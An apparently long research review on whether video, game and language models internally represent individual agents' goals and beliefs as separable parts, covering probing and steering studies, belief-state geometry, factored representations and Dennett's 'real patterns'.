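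A version of the model with only one player's view and actions made further mistakes. When another car stayed out of view for longer than the model's window of past frames, it was often gone when the camera turned back. Sometimes a car merged into the ball and never came out. The four-player model largely avoided losing cars, and Hu and colleagues never saw it merge one into the ball. Its attention also shows a form of recognition across cameras, though not across time. In Player 2's view, attention from a position on Player 1's car went mainly to the same car in the other views that included it.

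Hu and colleagues measured control with a second network that predicts which buttons were pressed from the generated video. For one of their models, this network did 0.91 times as well on generated video as on a faithful copy of the real video. But they used this measure on single-player models, where it can't detect Player 2's jump appearing on Player 3's car. A direct test would run the four-player model twice from the same frames and swap two players' button presses in the second run. Those two players' cars should then respond to each other's buttons, while the other two cars should change only as much as the game requires.

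They also sometimes withheld a player's actions during training, so the model had to generate that car's behaviour itself. When they withhold a player's actions from the finished model, the car keeps moving and competing for the ball. They describe the model as emulating a theory of mind, which goes further than the evidence. The model has learned how these bots tend to drive, and the stray boosts at kickoff show how much of that can be habit. Their main probe of the model's activations reads the position, orientation and velocity of the cars and the ball, but doesn't test whether the model represents a car as trying to block a shot.

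### People together, and moving shapes

Encoders make it easier to study whether video models pick up aims at all, because researchers can compare their representations with people's judgments. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) had 245 people look at sets of three short clips, each showing two people interacting, and choose the odd one out. They used the 49,484 choices to measure how alike people find any two clips, then checked how well the distances between clips in each model's representations predicted this measure. Because people don't agree perfectly, the highest R² a model could be expected to reach was about 0.213.

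| What predicts people's judgments | R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version), as trained | 0.058 | 27% |
| X3D-M, the best video model as trained | 0.124 | 58% |
| One-sentence captions, through a language model | 0.134 | 63% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version), fine-tuned on people's choices | 0.165 | 77% |

One-sentence captions of the clips predicted the judgments more than twice as well as V-JEPA did. Their lead over the best video model is too small to mean much, since estimates like these can easily be off by 0.05. Garcia and Isik suggest that captions do well because they describe what people are doing in abstract terms, such as boxing for fun or fighting in anger, while video models encode more about movements and objects.

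The fine-tuning changed less than 2% of V-JEPA's parameters and didn't use the test clips. When Garcia and Isik instead fine-tuned the model to copy the similarities between captions, it reached only 0.123, so the version trained on people's choices had learned something from them that the captions don't contain.

The next test used animations of two geometric shapes that move like agents, without faces, bodies or much scenery. A linear probe on the original V-JEPA classified the kind of interaction correctly 55% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. After the fine-tuning, which used only videos of people, accuracy rose to 81% (margin of error 72% to 87%), about the same as the 83% agreement among people.

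This is good evidence that V-JEPA's activations contained information relevant to social interaction that a little training could bring out. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the fine-tuned model had also learned from people's answers. The label also describes an interaction as a whole, so a probe could predict it with some accuracy from the shapes' speeds and the distance between them, without any information about which shape has which goal. A classifier that used only those measurements would provide the missing baseline.

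### Beliefs, with and without words

Video-language models let researchers ask more specifically what a particular character believes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a video version of the false-belief task, set in a small grid of three rooms. An agent can see what happens outside its room only if the door is open, so a closed door leaves it with an outdated belief.

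The researchers gave the model LLaVA-Next-Video a clip, a written description of the same events and a statement about the agent's belief. Linear probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers onwards, could predict whether the statement was correct. As with the probes on stories about Noor's oat milk, the model might have computed this only after it received the statement. It could also have used the description and not the video. The researchers had 148 examples for training the probes and choosing the best heads, and with so many heads, a few will score well by chance.

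Steering along the probes' directions raised accuracy from 53% to 64% on true beliefs and from 43% to 52% on false ones. The share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22%, still below the 25% expected from independent guesses. The unsteered model scored so low because it usually gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed, a pattern that steering mostly broke.

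The results for the second model, Qwen2-VL, are inconsistent. With steering, it reportedly answered 60.4% of true-belief versions and 97.4% of false-belief versions correctly, but got both versions right in only 31.2% of stories. If all three figures come from the same stories, it must have gotten both right in at least 57.8%.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested people and unsteered models with the video, the description or both, which shows what the description contributes. The table gives the percentage of stories for which both versions were answered correctly.

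| | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 23.6 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

With video only, none of the five models tested scored above 7.2%. With text only, Doubao-1.5-Pro got every pair right and DeepSeek-V3 got 84.4%. The text states who moved and what each agent could perceive, which a model would otherwise have to work out from seven frames. But GPT-4o, given the same text, got every false belief right and only 14.2% of the true ones, so it seems to have treated the task as a familiar puzzle in which the character is always mistaken. These are older models, and newer ones may do much better.

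### The goals of whoever holds the camera

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) left out the descriptions and used real videos filmed from the point of view of the person acting. The models answered multiple-choice questions about that person's goal, belief and next action. Because the person is behind the camera, a model can answer without following or recognising anybody.

| Percentage correct | Goal | Belief | Next action |
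|---|---|---|---|
| People (given the last 30 seconds) | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, steered | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL was about as good as people at naming goals but far worse at the other two questions. A goal may often be obvious from the surroundings, since someone with a knife and a chopping board is probably making a meal. The next action depends on details such as what the person has already chopped.

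A side experiment supports this. When the researchers added random noise to the video, LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy on goals fell from 61.5% to 47.0%. On beliefs it fell only from 38.9% to 35.3%, and on actions it rose slightly, from 24.0% to 25.1%. The model was evidently using the video to answer questions about goals. It might have done as well on actions without the video, by choosing whichever answer sounded likely.

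Liu and colleagues looked for goals inside the model by giving it the same video with either the right answer or a wrong one, then training probes to tell the two cases apart. Probes on heads in the middle layers did this best, especially for goals. But like the belief probes, these probes detect whether an answer fits, and they may do so partly from its wording. Running the same probes on the same answers without the video would show how much the wording contributes.

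### How characters behave in generated videos

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests video generators by what they make characters do, rather than by asking questions about the characters. It uses 135 prompts based on 15 classic psychology experiments. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table but can't get it, while a boy watches from nearby. The prompt leaves out what happens next. If the boy in the video fetches the pen, the generator has produced behaviour that fits the woman's aim.

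A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each video on five yes-or-no criteria. Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% and Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, while six other generators scored between 27.6% and 56.4%. On scenes where the right way to help depends on what someone else can see, Sora 2 Pro scored 84.4%, and no other generator scored above 53.3%.

Only some of the five points behind these percentages concern social behaviour. Others cover following the prompt and looking physically plausible, so the percentages aren't the share of scenes in which the characters behaved as the social situation required. In one video, a woman was supposed to draw a man's attention to a drawer by looking at it, but the two just talked to each other. The video still got one point out of five for its appearance. When people judged a sample of 160 videos, they were more lenient than Gemini about appearance and stricter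 about whether the social logic worked.

Peng and colleagues also varied how many clues, such as glances and gestures, each prompt included. The two weaker commercial generators did worse with fewer clues, but Sora 2 Pro went from 73.8% on the easiest prompts to 79.4% on the hardest. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that Sora 2 Pro can infer intentions from very few clues. It could also mean that the generator follows a script in which bystanders help. Pairs of scenes in which the woman either drops the pen by accident or throws it in the bin would separate the two explanations. If the boy hands the pen back in both scenes, the generator is following a script.

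The 15 tasks include no false-belief task, because the Sally-Anne story takes longer to tell than the 5 to 10 seconds of video these generators can produce. All the prompts are text, which a text encoder processes before the video network runs, so the inference that the boy will help could come from the encoder rather than the video network.

### A fair test for goals inside a generator

None of these studies trained a probe to find a character's goal in a video generator's activations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template, although it is about physics. It examines whether generators represent the difference between possible and impossible events, even if their own videos sometimes break physical laws.

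The difficulty is that a generator starts from noise and so has no internal states for a clip that somebody filmed. Esmati and colleagues recover approximate ones by running the generator backwards. The generators they studied have learned a velocity v, which gives the direction in which a compressed video Z should change as time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean video). To go back by a small step Δt, they compute

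Z(t − Δt) ≈ Z(t) − Δt × v(Z(t), t)

After 100 such steps, they have a whole path from the real clip to noise and can save the activations along it. Adding random noise directly to the clip, as in the ball experiment, is quicker, but it generally puts the video off the path the generator would have taken to produce the clip.

Linear probes on the activations of the video generator WAN distinguished possible from impossible events with 81.3% accuracy on average, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video fed into WAN scored 50%, which is chance. The network had therefore made the information much easier to read, but a linear probe on the input is a weak baseline because it can't, for instance, compare an object's positions in different frames.

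To adapt this to goals, a researcher could animate many scenes with the brothers in the square and assign each brother a random destination, independent of the other's. The clips would have to end well before anyone arrived, because a diffusion model processes all the frames at once and would otherwise find the destination in the last few. The probe would have to predict the destination better than each brother's position, last step and direction of gaze do, and better than probes on the compressed input and on an untrained copy of the network. Since the researcher knows the rule the brothers use to choose their routes, Bayes' rule would give the exact limit on how accurately their destinations can be predicted from the clip. Moving the bus stop in some scenes would distinguish a brother who wants the bus from one who habitually keeps to the right. Every clip should have either no text prompt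 or the same neutral one, so that the prompt doesn't reveal the goal.

If the probe succeeded, the researcher could let the generator continue a clip and steer one brother's goal towards the bus stop. For this part, the brothers should wear different hats so that a viewer can tell them apart. In some clips, both should then pass behind the van, and the steering should stop there so that any later effect depends on what the model has kept.

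| What happens after the edit | What the model probably represents |
|---|---|
| Both brothers turn towards the bus stop | an aim that belongs to the whole scene |
| Whoever walks through the edited part of the picture turns | an aim tied to a place |
| The right brother turns, but not if he has been behind the van | an aim tied to a body while it is visible |
| The right brother turns, even after the van | an aim tied to that brother |

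## What would count as a boundary around a represented agent

A researcher who wants to steer one brother towards the bus stop, or to calm Cal without calming Ben, needs to know which part of the model's activations represents only that person. There may be no such part, and to find out, we first have to define what would count as one and distinguish it from the agent's outline in the picture or text, which is much easier to see.

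### Outlines in the scene and parts of the state

A *scene boundary* separates an agent from everything else in the scene. It is the outline of a body in a video, the set of discs of one colour in Othello, or the lines that follow a speaker's name in a transcript. A *state boundary* separates the directions in the model's activations that carry information about the agent from all other directions. A represented agent with a state boundary is a *bounded entity* in the model.

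Agents can be clearly separate in a model's inputs or outputs without being represented separately in its internal state. OverSeer generates videos in which two Minecraft players have separate bodies, but its code for a fixed camera combines everything that moves. In two-person dialogues with every line labelled by speaker, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the present speaker's emotion and for the other speaker's, but none that stayed tied to one person when the speaker changed.

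A state boundary doesn't require a visible outline of the agent either. In a video filmed from a cook's point of view, the cook is mostly out of frame, but a model could still represent the cook's goal in a separate subspace.

The two kinds of boundary can also cut across each other. Li, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow*, consider a meeting in which a manager and a designer express a standpoint that the engineer doesn't. The standpoint is a latent variable with three properties: whose remarks express it, whether earlier discussion influences it, and whether it influences what comes next. Dividing a model's activations by speaker would split this variable between the manager and the designer. Li, Zhang and Zheng prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover all three properties from the remarks and match them to the right variable. But the proof lets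 the numbering of the variables change from one moment to the next, so it doesn't establish that a variable at one moment is the same as a variable at another.

### Five tests

Suppose Ann and Ben take turns stepping across a hall with two doors, and a model predicts each step. Ann has a goal (to reach one of the doors), a belief (perhaps that the other door is locked) and a trait (she walks fast). A researcher finds a part of the model's state that seems to be about her. Call this part Ann's record. Five tests would show whether it has a boundary.

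| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The record carries information about Ann and almost none about Ben | The same directions carry information about both |
| Binding | Ann's goal, belief and speed all go to Ben when an experimenter exchanges the two walkers' labels | Her goal goes to Ben, but her belief or speed does not |
| Persistence | The record still concerns Ann when it is Ben's turn to move | The record now concerns Ben, because it describes whoever moves next |
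| Selective intervention | Changing the goal in the record changes the prediction of Ann's next step but not of Ben's | Both predictions change, or neither does |
| Screening off | Given the record and the visible scene, the rest of the state adds nothing to predictions of Ann's next step | The rest of the state improves those predictions |

Some of these tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.014, so two unrelated probes will probably be almost at right angles. Showing separation therefore requires a probe limited to Ann's directions to decode her goal well and Ben's badly. The screening-off test is trivial to pass if the record is the whole state, because nothing is left that could improve the predictions. So the tests are informative only if the same small part of the state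 passes all of them.

Separation can also seem to fail when two agents' records share features only because the agents are alike. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that when a chatbot plays a persona, the persona keeps a core of features associated with the chatbot's usual Assistant character, but diverges from that character progressively through the layers. Characters in stories the chatbot writes lack that core. Similar overlap between Ann's and Ben's records wouldn't matter as long as the model could hold different values for each of them.

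Screening off has to account for the visible scene because much of the information that helps predict an agent isn't specific to that agent. Maia-2, for example, uses the same facts about the board to predict the moves of players of every rating.

Feng and Steinhardt provide a good template for binding and selective intervention. In one experiment, they replaced the activations for the first person's country with those for a country from another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for the first person and the original answer for the second. They also gradually moved the activations for the two people past each other in the text. The answers barely changed, so the model apparently matched people to countries by their labels rather than their positions.

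Each person in these texts has only one property, though, and no study seems to have tested whether a goal, a belief and a trait all follow the same label. Such a test should include more than two agents, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position labels become less distinct in the middle of a long list.

### Slots that characters pass through

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, came close to running several of these tests on one model. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters, with four sentences about each that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience. At the end of every sentence, they tried to read the traits of all the characters described so far. Their probe has several sets of weights, called *slots*, and learns which slot to use for each character at each point:

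p = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_kᵀ h)

Here h is the activation vector, W_k contains the weights of slot k, and α_k is the share that slot k contributes for the character. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the 15 traits.

One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). So when the model reads about Bob after Alice, it represents Bob's trait and Alice's in largely separate directions, which meets the separation criterion.

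But when Carol's description begins, her trait goes into the slot that held Bob's, and Bob's trait shifts to the slot for the previous character. The same happened in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and no slot stayed with either speaker throughout. These slots fail the persistence test, as "mine" and "yours" do in Othello-GPT.

A test of selective intervention has to specify which behaviour should change, as Bogdan and Lindsey's interventions show. On lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they replaced the activations at Bob's sentence with activations from a list where someone else came before him. This affected the model's answer about who came after Alice. Steering the previous-character slot also made the model more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits.

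However, when they changed Alice's trait and replaced only the activations at Bob's sentence, this had almost no effect on whether the model reported that anybody was tall, and no effect on its answer about who the tall character was. For these questions, the model used the activations at Alice's own sentence. It has two copies of the information about Alice and uses them for different purposes, so an edit to one copy could look perfectly selective on one question and ineffective on another.

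A model's ability to keep characters apart also seems to depend on whether the text separates them. Bogdan and Lindsey tested a range of models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which the two swap roles for drinks. The word "food" has to carry links to both people. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often failed too. A model that learned one of the two links and guessed the other would score 75%. Most models were almost perfect when each link had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the difficult version, so they may have a better way to bind two people at one word. The other models apparently rely on boundaries in the text to separate characters in their internal state. The lookback mechanism also depends on the text in a similar way, because it stores what each character knows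 at the words about that character's actions.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Another line of research starts with what an ideal predictor would need to keep track of and then looks for it in the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*. At each step, such a process emits a symbol and moves to a new hidden state (or stays where it is), with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A predictor that sees only the symbols can keep a belief state η, which lists a probability for each hidden state, and update it after each symbol x:

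η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The hall is a simple case in which the hidden state is a visitor's goal and never changes. The matrix for a step to the left has 0.6 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If η starts as (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.30, 0.05). Dividing by its sum, 0.35, gives the new belief state (0.86, 0.14), as in the earlier table.

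When there are three hidden states, two of the probabilities determine the third, so we can draw any belief state as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the belief states of an ideal predictor form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's residual stream to the ideal belief states, and found a two-dimensional subspace where the activations formed nearly the same pattern.

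The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data reproduced it on the rest. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

The network also retained more than it needed to predict the next symbol. Another process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Some of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) but not distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

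For this process, the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. A model might similarly spread its representation of an agent's goal over several layers if the goal will matter later but doesn't affect the next word. Probing one layer would then miss part of the model's representation of the agent.

Evidence from more natural text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary prose while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on this network predicted the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer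 with access to Gemma's probabilities. But the probe's R² was still 0.41 on a network trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so most of the score came from recognising the effects of each direction, and relatively little from learning how the directions follow one another.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked in Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that had not been deliberately planted there. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test in which a position within the shape had to predict the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also had some support from steering, and it seems to represent grammatical person, as in "I", "you" and "they". Its steering score was 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best randomly assembled group of features. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even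 if they hold up, this shape would not be a record of a particular agent, because any speaker can fill the role of "I".

### Eight dimensions or four

A belief state covers everything hidden at once, including the hidden states of several agents. Suppose a model follows two independent agents, each with three possible hidden states. There are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A *joint* representation has a probability for each combination, and because these sum to one, it varies in 8 dimensions. A *factored* representation has a separate triangle for each agent, which takes only 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions. If the agents are independent, the factored version loses nothing, because multiplication recovers the probability of every combination:

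p(i, j) = p(i) × p(j)

For N such agents, the joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one needs 2N. That is 242 versus 10 dimensions for five agents, and 59,048 versus 20 for ten.

Only the factored representation gives each agent a separate part of the state, but a linear probe can also succeed on the joint representation. The probability that Ann is in a given hidden state is the sum of three of the nine joint probabilities, and the probe can compute that sum. Probes could therefore read both agents' goals perfectly from a state that has no boundary between the two agents.

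To distinguish the two representations, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, counted the dimensions that a transformer uses. Their data came from five independent processes, each of which needs two dimensions. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The network received only the token's number, with nothing to indicate that token 347, say, stood for five separate outputs, so the processes had no scene boundaries.

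After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The factored representation would need 10 dimensions to reach that level, and the joint representation would need 135. The separation began in the token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer.

To find the directions for each process, the researchers varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14 when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the processes shared few directions. This count can't show that the subspaces are at right angles, because two lines can point in different directions without being perpendicular. The researchers therefore also measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces:

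overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The θs are the angles between the two subspaces, and k is the number of dimensions in the smaller one. An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means one lies inside the other. During training, the overlap dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two main dimensions of each, as expected if each process needs two dimensions. The drop is also evidence that the right angles came from training and not just from the large number of dimensions.

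The residual stream in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full 242-dimensional joint representation. A network with a 480-dimensional residual stream had plenty of room for it and still learned the factored representation. Older recurrent networks also tended to learn factored representations, though less sharply.

This is good evidence of separation, but it does not settle the other tests. The researchers did not edit one subspace to see whether only one process's predictions changed. Each process also determined the same component of the token throughout, so the experiment could not distinguish a process's identity from its role. If two processes swapped components halfway through a sequence, an experimenter could see whether each subspace followed its process or stayed with the component.

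### When agents affect each other

Factoring doesn't require complete independence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues also trained a network on a chain of processes, each depending on the outputs of those before it. This network used about 10 dimensions too. It can compute every output from the tokens, and given those outputs, one process's hidden state provides no further information about another's.

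The general condition is that the matrix for each token must be a product of separate matrices, one for each part:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾

The symbol ⊗ means that the probability of any joint change is the product of the probabilities of the separate changes. The beliefs about the parts must also be independent at the start.

Ann and Ben violate the starting condition if they have agreed to use the same door. Before anyone moves, the model should give a probability of 50% to both wanting the left door and 50% to both wanting the right. Each person's own odds are even, as they would be for strangers, so two separate records can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose Ben then steps left. If they are strangers, the probability that Ann's next step goes left remains 0.35. If they have an agreement, Ben's step is as much evidence about Ann's goal as about his own, and the probability rises to 0.53.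 The model could handle this with one record of the door the pair wants, but there would then be a single boundary around both people and none between them.

The researchers also broke the independence condition by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. Suppose the camera in the hall sometimes shows footage from another day. If Ben's movements look wrong, the footage is probably old, so Ann's movements in it are weaker evidence too. Beliefs about Ann and Ben become linked even though the two never interact.

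Networks trained on such noisy data compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, then later expanded into more. They stayed close to the factored form with up to 5% random tokens, but increasingly departed from it with 10% or more. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when factoring makes predictions worse. The later expansion suggests that a boundary between two linked agents might weaken as a model improves.

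In conversations and most games, influence runs in both directions, which none of these experiments tested. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, developed a theory of how to divide a model of the world into parts, but they too limited it to systems where influence runs one way. They call extending it to feedback an open challenge. Their measure, *intransducibility*, turns screening off into a number. Let X be an agent's inputs, Y its actions and R its record in the state. For each moment, they calculate

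I(future R and Y ; past X, R and Y | present R, future X)

One way to test for a boundary is to measure how much information the past still provides about the agent's future, given the agent's present record and its coming inputs. If the total over all moments is zero, the record works as a separate module.

They illustrate this with a model of a Mars rover. What the rover's camera sees depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation is a separate module. The battery and the heating form one coupled module, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater depends on the battery. Two people in conversation would probably also form one coupled module.

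This result would not prove that the two people lack separate records. Suppose X consists of Ben's steps, and Ben reacts to Ann. His later steps depend both on what she does next and on what happened earlier. Taking them as given therefore creates a link between her future and the past, even if her record is complete. The screening-off test in the table avoids this problem by predicting only Ann's next step from what has happened so far.

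Two agents can influence each other without violating the condition for factoring. If Ann and Ben arrive with independent goals, and each reacts only to steps in the model's input, the matrices are still products, because each person's next step depends only on their own hidden state and those visible steps. Factoring fails when the data leave out some of what connects them, such as a plan they made elsewhere, a glance that a transcript omits, or which of them made a remark. These gaps are common among friends, colleagues and rivals, so the result may not hold for the people whose goals a researcher would most want to tell apart.

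Even when factoring works, agents who watch each other complicate the separation test. If Ann is guessing which door Ben wants, her guess is one of her beliefs and belongs in her record. It will usually change along with the model's estimate of Ben's goal, since both depend on his steps. A probe for Ben's goal could therefore succeed on Ann's record, and the record would seem to fail the test. Researchers could separate the two estimates with cases where Ann misses one of Ben's steps, as Noor missed the swap of the milk. But if Ann sees everything in the model's input and reasons as well as the model does, the two estimates are always the same, and there is no need for the model to store them separately.

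## Whether an agent known only through its predicted behaviour can be located

Experiments can show whether a particular network has a separate part for Ann, but they do not settle whether we should expect a model to have one just because it predicts her well. One argument is that accurate prediction requires such a part, and another is that it does not guarantee one. According to one tradition in philosophy, the search may also rest on a mistaken idea of what an agent is.

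### Prediction needs compact information

Andreas argues that language models are models of agents in a narrow sense. While predicting text, they sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. These representations then affect the predictions, much as a real author's state of mind affects the writing. To conclude from this that researchers can locate the author, we need some further steps:

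1. To predict an agent accurately in new situations, a model needs information about whatever stays the same between situations, such as the agent's goal.
2. This information is compact, because one goal accounts for a great many actions.
3. A model can reuse compact information in many predictions.
4. Researchers can find and change whatever a model reuses.

Andreas's account of writing supports the claim about compactness. On that account, a writer's beliefs and desires affect a sentence only through the intention behind it, so a model with a good estimate of that intention could predict the sentence without working out the beliefs and desires.

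One of Andreas's examples fits the argument closely. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. The network's state contained 4,096 numbers, one of which predicted by itself whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. The researchers controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding that number at its highest or lowest value. But an attitude to one product is a small part of a reviewer, and Andreas describes results like this as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

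Information about an author can also carry over between subjects. Andreas cites a test with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Language models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts were relevant to the facts in the questions. This is good evidence that the models reuse information about the author, but the researchers changed the author by changing the text, so they did not locate a representation of the author inside the model.

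The weakest step in the argument is from compact information to something researchers can find. Radford's network had to fit everything it kept from a review into one running state. A transformer can attend to every earlier word, so it can infer an author's intention anew each time a prediction depends on it, much as Llama combined Bob's actions and observations only when the question arrived. The information still has to reach the final vector before it can affect the next word, and researchers can look for it there. But this supports only the much weaker conclusion that they should find something about the agent at the moments when it matters, which need not be a lasting record.

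Andreas also points out that systems that learn latent variables without labels often learn the wrong ones, especially when several would explain the data equally well. A model might therefore reuse a compact variable that only roughly corresponds to an agent's intention.

### Many mechanisms can make the same predictions

The opposing argument starts from what training rewards:

1. Training penalises a network only for its predictions.
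2. Networks that work very differently inside can make the same predictions.
3. Only some of these networks have a separable part for the agent.

A network's accurate predictions therefore do not show that it has such a part. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) quotes a comparison by the philosopher W. V. Quine that makes the same point about people who speak the same language. They are like different bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the twigs and branches inside arranged differently in each bush.

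Some internal differences hardly matter to a researcher. Suppose that one layer of a network passes a vector h to the next, which multiplies it by a matrix W. If we replace h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, every prediction stays the same. M may spread an agent's goal over thousands of neurons, and anyone who examined neurons one at a time would then miss it. A linear probe would not. If the weights w read the goal from h, the weights wᵀM⁻¹ read it equally well from the new vector:

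wᵀh = (wᵀM⁻¹)(Mh)

To hide the goal from every linear probe, a network would have to encode it nonlinearly, and its later layers would have to decode it. The argument is therefore strong against a search for a single neuron but weaker against a search for a direction. It is also strong against a search for boundaries between agents, because a linear probe can read two agents' goals from a joint representation even if the network doesn't represent the agents separately.

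*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. Much later it learned a general method and then discarded what it had memorised. Both mechanisms gave the right answers to the training examples, so those answers could not show which one the network was using, but its answers to new examples could. This is why the argument from compact information has to specify new situations. However, even a network that does well in new situations may lack a boundary around the agent.

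Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried to show directly that networks with the same goal can have very different internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

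Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because their classifiers had to work from the weights of networks that were not in their training data. A probe for an agent's goal is instead trained and used on the activations of a single network. A probe moved from one language model to another would usually fail too, but that would not show that the models lack the information. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the failure may reflect the kind of classifier they used.

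A good reply to the argument from many mechanisms is that a possible mechanism may still be very unlikely. Training by small adjustments favours some solutions over others, and transformers learned factored representations even when they had room for joint ones. However, those transformers were small and trained on artificial data, and noise partly undid the factoring. The argument therefore still supports its modest conclusion that good predictions are a reason to look for a separate part, and that only examining the network can show whether it exists.

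### Agents as patterns

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. *Real Patterns* addresses the worry that such beliefs and desires are merely useful fictions. Its first example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the pattern takes far fewer, even with a list of the misprinted dots. As misprints increase, that list grows until the description is no shorter than listing every dot, and the pattern no longer exists.

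The same test works for behaviour. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict what happens next by calculating every cell, or by working out which move a good chess player would make. The second method is far quicker, but it could be wrong.

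An argument against searching for parts goes like this:

1. Data contain a real pattern whenever some description of them is shorter than a full list of the items.
2. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals shorten an account of people's behaviour enormously.
3. To have beliefs and goals is just to behave in a way that fits such a pattern.

If this is right, anyone who looks for the part that contains an agent's goal has misunderstood what a goal is. Dennett's own claim is weaker. He concludes that the evidence does not yet justify the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain, but not that the view must be false.

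Dennett also shows how a clear pattern can exist without a clear original. One way to make the striped picture is to print perfect stripes and then add errors. Another is to scatter dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly pick a tiny strip and give all its dots the majority colour. This produces fairly sharp stripes, although no stage contained perfect ones. The beliefs we attribute to people could similarly be much tidier than anything in their brains.

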